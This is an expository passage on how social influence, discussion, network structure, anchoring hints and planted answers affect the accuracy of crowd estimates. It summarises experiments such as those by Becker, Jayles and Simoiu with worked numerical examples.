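Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people might need to hear reasons as well as numbers. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania 16 questions, which everyone first answered alone. In one condition, students then answered again. In the other two, they first spent 90 seconds discussing each question in an online chat with a group of eight to ten people. The chat page showed everyone's first answers and confidence ratings, and each person then gave a private second answer. Students in one discussion condition were paid for their own accuracy, and those in the other were paid for the accuracy of their group's median. Each condition had between 92 and 96 students.

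Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. In each discussion condition, students improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions. The table shows the median individual error before and after for four questions. The discussion figures are for students paid for their own accuracy.

| Question | True answer | Error when working alone | Error with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
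| Height of the tallest building, feet | 2,723 | 1,770 → 1,673 | 1,723 → 1,148 |
| Population of London, millions | 7.83 | 4.83 → 4.83 | 4.83 → 2.23 |
| Length of the longest music video, minutes | 39.52 | 28 → 26.8 | 25 → 15 |
| Americans who have a pet, % | 63 | 13 → 16 | 23 → 25 |

Because these are individuals' errors, some of the improvement could come from people moving closer together, as in the example of the $100 prize. But the change for London is hard to explain that way. Someone who guessed 3 million would have an error of 4.83 million. If most people guessed about that low or lower, moving closer together would not have halved the typical error unless the centre of the guesses also rose.

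On every question, the group's aggregate answer after discussion was less accurate than the best first answer in the group. This is a demanding standard, because the person with the best answer could be different for each question.

Gürçay and colleagues found no systematic rise in confidence, but this may not contradict the Zurich result. They asked people in the discussion groups how many other members they would outperform, and everyone in a group can become more certain of their answers without expecting to outperform more of the others.

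The two studies' results on accuracy also differ less than they appear to. When Gürçay and colleagues applied their own measure of error and statistical tests to the Zurich data, they found that influence had improved accuracy there too. When they applied the Zurich measure to their own data, they reached almost the same conclusions as the Zurich study. The Zurich measure was based on the ratio of each answer to the truth, while Gürçay and colleagues measured the distance between the two. Their tests also compared each person's answers before and after influence, which makes small improvements easier to detect.

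The reason discussion helped is less clear. Three raters classified each line of the chats. Groups did better when their members stated more estimates and changed them more often, and worse when members asked for an expert or questioned others' claims. Gürçay and colleagues suggest that people asked more questions when they knew little. Together, the types of comment explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

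Gürçay and colleagues also propose a formula for how people revise. Each person averages their own first answer with the group's median, weighting their own answer by the share of the group they expect to beat. Suppose someone in a group of ten guesses 400, expects to beat seven of the others, and sees a median of 1,000. Their new answer is 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 580. Under this formula, confident people have more influence on the group, which helps only if they are also more accurate.

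### Equal and centralised networks

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether accurate people change their answers less than others do, and varied who could see whom. Their 1,360 participants worked online in groups of 40 and gave three answers to each question. Between answers, people in a network saw the average answer of the people they were linked to.

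In the 13 *equal* networks, everyone was linked to four other people. In the 13 *centralised* networks, one randomly chosen person was linked to the other 39, who had no links to one another. The person in the centre saw the average of everyone else's answers, while the others saw only that person's answer. Nobody knew the shape of their network. People in eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

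Some groups estimated calories, coins, candies and the total price of several products. Others estimated percentages, such as the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. The table gives errors as multiples of the standard deviation of the first answers, so that different questions can be compared.

| Groups | Spread of answers | Average individual error | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
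| Equal networks | 0.96 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.62 |
| Control groups | 0.97 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.69 → 0.68 |

The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 equal networks, but it improved much less than individual answers did. Its error fell by about 0.10 on average in the seven networks that estimated percentages, and by about 0.04 in the six that estimated quantities and prices. In four of those six, it hardly changed. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that sharing answers improves a crowd's price estimates.

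The mean can improve if people with worse answers move further towards their neighbours' average. Becker and colleagues found that they did, even after allowing for the greater distance they usually have to go. Suppose the four people guessing the $100 prize all see the mean of $95. The two with the best guesses, $90 and $110, move a fifth of the way towards it, to $91 and $107. The other two move three fifths of the way, from $60 to $81 and from $120 to $105. The new mean is $96, $1 closer to the truth.

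In the centralised networks, the result depended on the person in the centre.

| Direction in which the centre pulled the group | Error of the mean |
|---|---|
| Towards the truth | 0.56 → 0.32 |
| Away from the truth | 0.84 → 1.01 |

The person in the centre could help the group without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, someone in the centre who says 120 is further off than the mean but still pulls it towards the truth.

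An organiser could try to put a reliably accurate person in the centre, but these tasks offered little basis for choosing one. The average correlation between a person's errors on different types of question was about 0.04 for quantities and prices, and 0.03 for percentages. Because each person's accuracy varied so much across types of question, giving one person a large influence is close to a gamble.

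Accurate people do not always stick to their answers more firmly than others. Some questions suggest a wrong answer that seems obviously right. According to *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a report on laboratory experiments, groups whose members influence one another can easily get such questions wrong. People who first admitted they were unsure learned more from others than people who had confidently given the wrong answer.

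### Why the first answers matter

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, argue that influence is neither good nor bad in itself, because its effect depends on where the first answers lie relative to the truth. Their model gives each simulated person two tendencies. One pulls the person towards the group's arithmetic mean with strength α, and the other pulls them back to their own first answer with strength β. Apart from small random changes, the person's answer settles where the two pulls balance:

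final answer = (α × mean + β × first answer) / (α + β).

If the two strengths are equal, everyone ends up halfway between their first answer and the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean stays the same, because answers above it fall by as much in total as answers below it rise. But the median and the geometric mean both move towards the arithmetic mean. So when a few very high guesses put the arithmetic mean above the median, influence raises the median.

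Suppose five people guess that a product costs $50, $100, $200, $400 and $1,250. The median guess is $200 and the arithmetic mean is $400. The table shows the median's error for three possible true prices, depending on how far everyone moves towards the mean.

| | First answers | A quarter of the way | Halfway | All the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $200 | $250 | $300 | $400 |
| Error if the true price is $350 | $150 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
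| Error if it is $250 | $50 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| Error if it is $210 | $10 | $40 | $90 | $190 |

People behave the same way in all three cases. If the product costs $350, influence corrects most of the median's error. If it costs $210, the median is nearly right without influence, and influence makes it much less accurate. If it costs $250, a little influence improves the median, but a lot makes it worse.

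Mavrodiev and colleagues found the same three patterns in simulated crowds of 100.

| Crowd's typical first guess | Effect of influence on the crowd's error |
|---|---|
| 41% of the truth | Reduced it at almost every strength |
| 90% of the truth | Reduced it when mild, increased it when strong |
| 115% of the truth | Increased it at every strength |

This helps explain the Zurich results, because the median first answers there were too low and the arithmetic means too high. Students who saw the mean would tend to raise their answers towards the truth, and Lorenz and colleagues say this is why error fell slightly. Mavrodiev and colleagues say the Zurich groups' error increased, contrary to the original paper, but their model can account for the small decrease.

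The explanation also fits part of Becker and colleagues' data. When people in the equal networks estimated quantities and prices, moving the median towards the mean should have made it more accurate in 21 of 24 cases. For percentages, which have an upper limit and therefore fewer extreme guesses, this was true in only 18 of 35. The median became more accurate overall.

When the whole crowd errs in the same direction, nobody's first answer may be close enough to help. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how influence in a biased crowd concentrates answers around the wrong value, which can look like reliable agreement. The paper proposes using differences in how strongly people resist influence to improve the estimate. This could work where accurate people change their answers less, as they did in Becker and colleagues' networks, but not where the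 most stubborn people are confidently wrong.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, examined what happens when some people have more influence than others. In their model, the group's final estimate is

ω × one person's answer + (1 − ω) × the mean of everyone's answers,

where ω runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when one person decides alone. The influential person is a random member of the group.

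Giving a random person extra weight can improve the estimate. If a few people have guessed far too high, the arithmetic mean is too high as well, and a randomly chosen person is probably not one of those few. The results below use the five guesses above, a true price of $210 and ω set to one third.

| Influential person's guess | Group's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $283 | $73 |
| $100 | $300 | $90 |
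| $200 | $333 | $123 |
| $400 | $400 | $190 |
| $1,250 | $683 | $473 |

The plain mean of $400 is off by $190. Giving one person extra influence produces a better estimate in three cases out of five, the same estimate in one and a much worse estimate in the other. The average of the five errors is still $190, so unequal influence makes a better estimate more likely without reducing the average error. Almaatouq and colleagues measured success by how often the estimate improved, and they note that other measures can give different results. In this example, the median of the first answers would have been off by only $10, so using it is a simpler way to guard against extreme guesses.

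To test the model, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four published experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. For each question, they measured whether the first answers were closer to a bell curve or to a log-normal distribution, which is skewed by a long upper tail. The more skewed the first answers were, the more likely a group's mean was to improve after people interacted. Unequal influence gave better results than equal influence for questions with skewed answers, and worse results for the others.

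This depends on Almaatouq and colleagues' assumption that any exchange of answers makes influence less equal, because some people are more persuasive, more talkative or harder to persuade. That seems reasonable, but the improvement in skewed groups could also have other causes. For example, people who see that everyone else's guess is far lower than theirs may realise they have made a mistake.

An organiser can check whether first answers are skewed without knowing the truth, but cannot tell whether they are too high or too low. Past questions of the same kind can show the usual direction of the error, but an organiser who knows that direction could correct the aggregate directly instead of hoping that influence will move it the right way.

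### When nobody answers alone first

Participants in Zurich, in the discussion groups and in Becker and colleagues' networks all answered independently before seeing anyone else's answer. On many websites, people see other people's opinions before forming their own. The 1,000-question experiment by Simoiu and colleagues tested both independent answers and answers given after seeing other people's.

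The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. One group saw no other answers, one saw the three most recent answers, one saw three answers from the most confident people so far, and one saw the running consensus. The consensus was the median for numerical questions and the three most popular options for multiple-choice questions. In every condition, the first three people to answer each question saw no other answers.

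The table shows the percentage of independent individuals that each crowd beat, with the earlier results for independent answers in the first row.

| What people saw | Single questions: numerical | Single questions: multiple choice | Whole subjects: numerical | Whole subjects: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 60 | 86 | 87 |
| Recent answers | 69 | 60 | 88 | 85 |
| Confident answers | 67 | 59 | 81 | 83 |
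| Running consensus | 63 | 57 | 81 | 80 |

Showing people the consensus significantly lowered the crowd's rank, except for numerical questions over whole subjects, where the drop could be due to chance. Showing recent or confident answers made no significant difference.

Showing people the consensus did harm because bad starts persisted. Simoiu and colleagues looked separately at the questions on which the first three people's combined answer ranked in the bottom half. Those three had seen no other answers, so a bad start was a matter of chance. The crowd recovered when later participants saw recent or confident answers, but not when they saw the consensus. Participants who saw the consensus stayed close to it even though the screen showed how few answers it was based on.

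The harm is clearer for multiple-choice questions than for numerical ones. On multiple choice, the crowd got 67% of answers right when people saw the consensus and 72% when they saw no one else's answers. On numerical questions, the crowd ranked lower with the consensus, but its average error was 19% of the true value, compared with 22% without it. A few very large errors can dominate such an average, which may explain why the two measures differ.

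*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people voted one after another between two answers. When voters could see how many people had already chosen each answer, individual votes were more accurate, but the majority was wrong more often.

A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose each voter would be right 60% of the time alone. Voters follow their own judgement until one answer is two votes ahead, and then they all vote for that answer. Starting from a tie, the next two votes are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Otherwise the vote is tied again. The right answer is therefore the first to get two votes ahead in 36 / (36 + 16), or 69%, of cases.

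Anyone who votes after that point is right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for someone judging alone. But the majority is also right only 69% of the time, because later votes just repeat the first few and add no information. A majority of 101 independent voters would be right about 98% of the time.

Real voters are less mechanical, so a wrong lead may not last. In a second, online experiment with larger groups, Frey and van de Rijt found that long sequences eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on hard questions showed no tendency to correct themselves.

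The same conflict between individual and collective accuracy arises in financial forecasting. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) studied Estimize, a website where people forecast companies' earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including other people's forecasts, gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it included less of that private information.

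Users who choose to look at more information may differ from other users in many ways. Da and Huang therefore worked with the website on experiments that hid information from randomly selected users for randomly selected stocks. The experiments confirmed that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. In November 2015, the website began hiding other people's forecasts from users until they had made their own.

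Simple arithmetic shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose ten people forecast a company's earnings per share with independent errors, typically of 10 cents, and no shared bias. In one case, they forecast separately. In the other, the first person publishes a forecast and each of the other nine averages it with their own.

| | Typical error of the nine later forecasters | Typical error of the mean of all ten |
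|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 10 cents | 3.2 cents |
| Everyone sees the first forecast | 7.1 cents | 5.7 cents |

The nine later forecasters are right to use the first forecast if they care only about their own accuracy. But the first person's forecast then makes up 55% of the average, and the other nine contribute 5% each. Someone who needs the most accurate consensus should therefore collect all the forecasts before showing them to anyone. Participants who want to improve their own forecasts can look at the others afterwards.

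### Debates in separate small groups

A crowd can preserve different views without keeping people apart. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) divided an audience of 5,180 people into groups of five. People first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. Each group then discussed some of the questions and agreed on an answer to each, and its members revised their own answers in private.

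The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Combining the answers of four groups (20 people in total) was enough to beat the average of the thousands of first answers.

The result is surprising because an average of thousands of independent answers has very little random error. For an average from 20 people to be more accurate, discussion must have removed some of the error that the whole crowd shared, or stopped extreme guesses from distorting the average. The groups did not talk to one another, so a mistake that spread through one group could not reach the others, and averaging could still cancel some of the differences between groups.

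Discussion made almost no difference for the three-person groups that estimated household prices. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but the type of question may matter. People can work out the height of a tower together, for instance by estimating the number of floors in a building of similar height. If nobody in a group has seen the price of a product, they may have little to reason about.

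## Hints, anchors and planted information

An organiser can choose which answers to show people, or supply a number from elsewhere, instead of letting answers circulate freely. Any hint, anchor or selected answer from the organiser is an *information cue*. People usually move part of the way towards a number they see, so a single cue moves everyone towards the same number and can add to the crowd's shared error or cancel some of it.

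Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, found that on hard estimation questions, people gave a median weight of 34% to the number they saw and 66% to their own first answer. According to Granovskiy (2015), people generally take too little account of others' estimates, which fits Lee and Shi's finding that participants made poor use of two other people's price estimates.

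Suppose the four people who guessed $60, $90, $110 and $120 for the $100 prize each move their guesses a third of the way towards a cue.

| Cue | Revised guesses | Average miss | Mean | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60, $90, $110, $120 | $20 | $95 | $5 |
| $80 | $67, $87, $100, $107 | $13.33 | $90 | $10 |
| $100 | $73, $93, $107, $113 | $13.33 | $96.67 | $3.33 |
| $110 | $77, $97, $110, $117 | $13.33 | $100 | $0 |

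All three cues make individuals more accurate by the same amount because they draw the guesses closer together. But the $80 cue doubles the crowd's error, while the $110 cue removes it. The false $110 cue works better than the true price because people move their guesses only a third of the way toward a cue, and a third of the way to $110 raises the mean by the $5 needed.

If people give the cue a weight of s, the new mean is (1 − s) × old mean + s × cue. Setting this equal to the truth gives the ideal cue:

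cue = truth + (truth − old mean) × (1 − s)/s.

If s is one third, the cue should overshoot the truth by twice the crowd's error. An organiser who gets the direction of that error wrong will make the crowd's estimate worse. If the prize cost $90, the mean guess of $95 would already be too high, and the $110 cue would raise the crowd's error from $5 to $10.

### Planting correct answers in a chain

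Jayles and colleagues ran their experiments in France and Japan. The main results come from 29 questions in France, for which people gave 5,394 first estimates and then revised them. The questions included city populations and astronomical quantities, about which most people know little.

Each chain had 20 real people, who answered one after another. Each person gave a private estimate, saw the geometric mean of the previous one or three revised estimates, and then revised their own. Without telling them, the researchers added 0, 5, 15 or 80 artificial participants who always gave the true answer, so planted answers made up 0%, 20%, 43% or 80% of the chain.

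With no planted answers, people's estimates moved closer together but the median did not become significantly more accurate. The median came closer to the truth as the researchers increased the number of correct answers they planted.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much improvement to expect. Suppose everyone gives the number they see a weight of s, and a fraction p of the chain consists of correct answers. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the share of the crowd's original error that remains is

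(1 − s) / [1 − s(1 − p)].

If s is one third, people keep two thirds of their own first answer. Planting 20% correct answers then leaves 91% of the error, planting 43% leaves 82%, and planting 80% leaves 71%. Even a chain made up almost entirely of correct answers would leave two thirds of the error, because of the weight people give their own first answer.

The real crowds improved more than a model with a constant average weight predicted. People gave more weight to a number the further it was from their own guess, up to a factor of about 300. When the number is close to the truth, this habit moves the worst guesses furthest.

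Confident people started out more accurate, but they tended to ignore the number, so they gained little from it. Once planted answers made up 43% of the chain, people who copied the number did better than those who kept their own answer, and at 80% the copiers were almost perfectly accurate. Copying worked only because the researchers had planted correct answers, which participants could not have known.

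### Why a false answer can work better

A crowd's median estimate is about 4,000 when the true value is 10,000, by the rule of thumb given earlier for large quantities. The table shows what happens if everyone then moves their estimate a third of the way towards a cue, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Cue | Revised median | Multiple of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
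| 10,000 | 5,400 | 0.54 |
| 63,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 |

Any cue between 4,000 and a million improves the median. A cue of a million, which is a hundred times too high, makes the crowd overestimate by no more than it underestimated before. A cue of 1,000, which is ten times too low, makes the crowd clearly less accurate because people already guess too low.

The 2017 experiment planted only true answers, so the benefit of false ones was a prediction from the researchers' model. *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020) tested that prediction with 180 people and 32 questions. Planted answers made up 0%, 20% or 43% of each chain. On a typical question, they ranged from about an eighth of the true answer to about 24 times it.

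Both the median and individual answers became more accurate over almost all of that range, and they improved most when the planted answers were too high. The improvement came mainly from the 61% of responses in which people compromised between their own estimate and the number they saw. In another 30%, people kept their first answer.

People were also more willing to compromise with high planted answers than with low ones. When planted answers made up 43% of the chain, 50% of people compromised with the lowest values and 68% with the highest. This partly protected the crowd from cues that would have made its underestimates worse.

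The model predicts that, at the 43% level, planted answers harm the median when they are below about 28% or above about 2,000 times the true value. The upper limit is far outside the range the researchers tested, so it is much less certain.

The evidence that false answers can help is stronger than the evidence that they help more than true ones. The 2020 chains contained no planted true answers, so Jayles and colleagues took that comparison from the 2017 experiment, which had different participants and a different set of questions. Randomly assigning true and false answers to the same questions would be a better test.

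Planting numbers is useless for finding unknown answers, because the organiser must know the truth to decide what to plant. It also deceives participants, who think the numbers come from other people. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how a crowd reacts to misinformation.

### Choosing which real answers to show

An organiser can also influence a crowd by showing people a selection of real answers from earlier participants. Andrew King and colleagues tried this at a university open day, where visitors guessed the number of sweets in a jar that held 752. *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* (Yong, 2011) reports the median guesses for groups who saw different cues.

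| What people saw | Median guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 751 | 0.1% too low |
| The previous guess, a random earlier guess or the mean of earlier guesses | 882 to 1,109, depending on the cue | 17% to 47% too high |
| The best guess so far | 795 | 6% too high |

People who saw the best guess also gave fewer extreme answers, and their median was about as accurate in groups of 10 as in groups of 70. *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?* (2012), which reports the experiment, concludes that copying successful people can make individuals and groups accurate, even when the groups are small.

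Showing people the best guess worked much better than showing them the other cues, but no better than showing them nothing. The independent median was only one sweet off, which left almost no room for improvement. That accuracy was partly luck, since the candy-jar crowd described earlier missed by 16.5%. As Yong points out, King also had to know the right answer to tell which guess was best. In practice, an organiser would have to rely on people's past records.

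The experiment in *Crowd control* used a selection rule that does not require the answer. The researchers put 216 German students in 18 groups of 12 and asked them 36 questions about large quantities. Each student gave an estimate, saw 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 of the other members' estimates, and then answered again. The researchers chose which estimates to show in three ways:

- **Random:** any members' estimates.
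- **Median:** the estimates closest to the group's median.
- **Raised median:** the estimates closest to a higher target, which they found by dividing the logarithm of the median by 0.9.

The 0.9 comes from the same rule of thumb, which the researchers based on 98 earlier questions. A median of 4,000 gives a target of about 10,000, and the students see the real estimates nearest to it. When students saw all 11 other estimates, there was nothing to select, so the three rules were identical.

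| Estimates shown | Improvement in the median | Improvement in individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Small | Substantial |
| Closest to the median | Small | Slightly larger than with random estimates |
| Closest to the raised median | Substantially larger | Slightly larger than with random estimates |

To check whether the results depended on a few questions, the researchers drew 10,000 new sets of 36 questions from the originals, allowing repeats. The raised target improved the median in every set, and improved it more than random selection did in all but about 0.2% of them.

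Even random estimates improved the median a little, because students gave more weight to numbers above their own than to numbers below. This habit helps when a crowd guesses too low. It may also help explain why King's visitors guessed too high after seeing a random earlier guess, since the median of their independent guesses was not too low.

Students also followed the estimates more when these were close together. The researchers had picked the estimates for being close to a target, which automatically made them similar, so their agreement was a less useful guide than it would be in a fair sample of the group. People seem to rely on agreement even when it is not very useful. Lim and Lee (2020), in *Utility and use of accuracy cues in social learning of crowd preferences*, asked people to predict how popular artworks would be and showed them one to three other predictions. The number of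 predictions was the most useful guide to how far people should revise, but they relied about as much on agreement and on their own confidence.

An organiser could correct the first answers directly instead of collecting a second round. Kao (2018) measured people's biases in counting tasks with hundreds of participants, to help develop better ways of combining their estimates. *Crowd control* tested a correction that divided the logarithm of every first answer by 0.9. This improved the median about as much as showing students the selected estimates did. But individual answers became less accurate, because the correction also raises answers that are already too high. If the truth is 10,000, a guess of 30,000 becomes about 94,000.

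Someone who needs only the crowd's answer can therefore use the correction, which is simpler and doesn't influence anyone. Showing participants selected estimates is better when they need good answers of their own.

Both methods depend on knowing how the crowd usually errs on that kind of question. The students' medians fell short by about the same amount on new questions as on old ones, which is reassuring evidence that the error is predictable for large quantities in general. Errors on prices may be less predictable. First bidders on The Price Is Right bid too low on expensive prizes but too high on cheap ones, so a rule that raised every estimate would have made the bids on cheap prizes less accurate.

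### Resistance to influence as a sign of knowledge

A cue can also help identify who knows the answer, if knowledgeable people are harder to influence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, by Madirolas and de Polavieja, tests this idea on the Zurich students' answers before and after feedback.

The method first calculates how much weight each person gave to the group:

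weight = (log of second answer − log of first answer) / (log of group's answer − log of first answer).

Someone who first says 200, sees a group answer of 800 and changes to 400 gives the group answer a weight of 0.5, because 400 is halfway between 200 and 800 on a logarithmic scale. The weight is 0 if they stick to 200.

The program then removes people one at a time, starting with those who gave the group the most weight, and calculates the geometric mean of the remaining people's first answers. It looks for groups of resisters whose mean differs from the whole crowd's by more than chance would explain, and averages the results for those groups. If it finds none, a second method looks for a cluster of people with low weights and similar answers.

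| Question | Truth | Whole crowd | People who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Registered rapes | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Registered assaults | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 |
| Population density, people per km² | 184 | 115 | 171 to 177, by the second method |

The resisters were within 8% of the truth on three of the four questions. On the fourth, about assaults, the paper's text gives their estimate as 6,654, which is still 28% too low. On the other two questions, about murders and Zurich's population growth, neither method found a separate group of resisters.

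The people who resisted were mostly different from question to question, so the method finds knowledge of a particular fact rather than general expertise. Asking people how confident they were did not work, because stated confidence was only weakly related to resistance, and the answers of those who said they were most confident did not differ significantly from the crowd's.

Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that people may have worked out the answer in different ways. The straight-line distance across the border is 288 km, close to the crowd's estimate. People who remembered how much the border winds would give a higher figure and have good reason to ignore the crowd's lower one.

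Another possible explanation is that the Zurich students gave less weight to low numbers than to high ones, as the students in *Crowd control* did. People who had guessed high would then resist the group whatever they knew. High guesses were better on these questions because the crowd was too low, so the same method might pick out the worst guesses for a quantity that people overestimate.

This remains possible because all six questions came from one experiment and the crowd underestimated every time. The researchers also tried several versions of the method on the same answers. A stronger test would fix one version in advance and use new questions, including some on which people guess too high.

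### True hints in a prediction game

Cues can shift predictions considerably even when they are true and aren't presented as other people's answers. Yasseri and Reher (2022), in *Fooling with facts*, studied this in Play the Future, a mobile game in which people predict stock prices, flight times, the weather and other outcomes. Over about a month, 549 users made about 13,000 predictions on 62 questions, without knowing they were in an experiment.

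Everyone saw one hint for each question and could unlock a second with a key, which was free but in limited supply. About 58 of the roughly 219 people who answered a typical standard question unlocked the second hint. It gave them either a low or a high number, which the researchers had assigned at random. The table shows three of the price questions. In the last one, the second hint was an invented prediction by a member of the game's staff.

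| What people predicted | First hint | Low second hint | High second hint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the last device Apple would announce at a conference | iPhone 8: $699 | Apple Watch: $399 | MacBook Air: $999 | $0 |
| Tesla's share price | A week earlier: $334.34 | That day's low: $326.00 | That day's high: $343.55 | $310.86 |
| Sotheby's share price | A week earlier: $59.06 | Staff prediction: $57.81 | Staff prediction: $60.31 | $55.84 |

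The researchers measured the effect with an *anchoring index*:

index = (median with high hint − median with low hint) / (high hint − low hint).

An index of 0 means the hints made no difference, and 1 means the two groups' medians were as far apart as the hints. The average was 0.61. At that rate, the $17.55 gap between the Tesla hints would put the two groups' median predictions about $10.70 apart. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of 0.49 in their 1995 laboratory experiments.

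The groups' predictions differed more when their hints were further apart, but the effect levelled off. Very high or low hints also made predictions more scattered, which suggests that some people followed them and others did not. The hints influenced experienced players about as much as occasional ones, and neither gender nor past accuracy made a significant difference.

The invented staff predictions had a stronger effect than the facts and left people's answers closer together.

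Some of the effect may have been reasonable, though Yasseri and Reher describe it as irrational. Last week's lowest share price is real information about the stock, and a staff member might know something about the question. People who chose to unlock a hint may also have been more willing to use it than other players, so the 0.61 may not apply to everyone. The comparison between low and high hints is still fair because each person got one or the other at random.

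The experiment measured how far hints moved predictions, not whether they made the crowd more accurate. In all three examples in the table, the outcome was below the low hint, so the low hint was more helpful. But for a flight from Toronto to Paris, the second hints were 6 hours 23 minutes and 6 hours 51 minutes, and the flight took 7 hours 4 minutes, so the high hint was more helpful. The researchers could not have known which hint would help when they wrote them.
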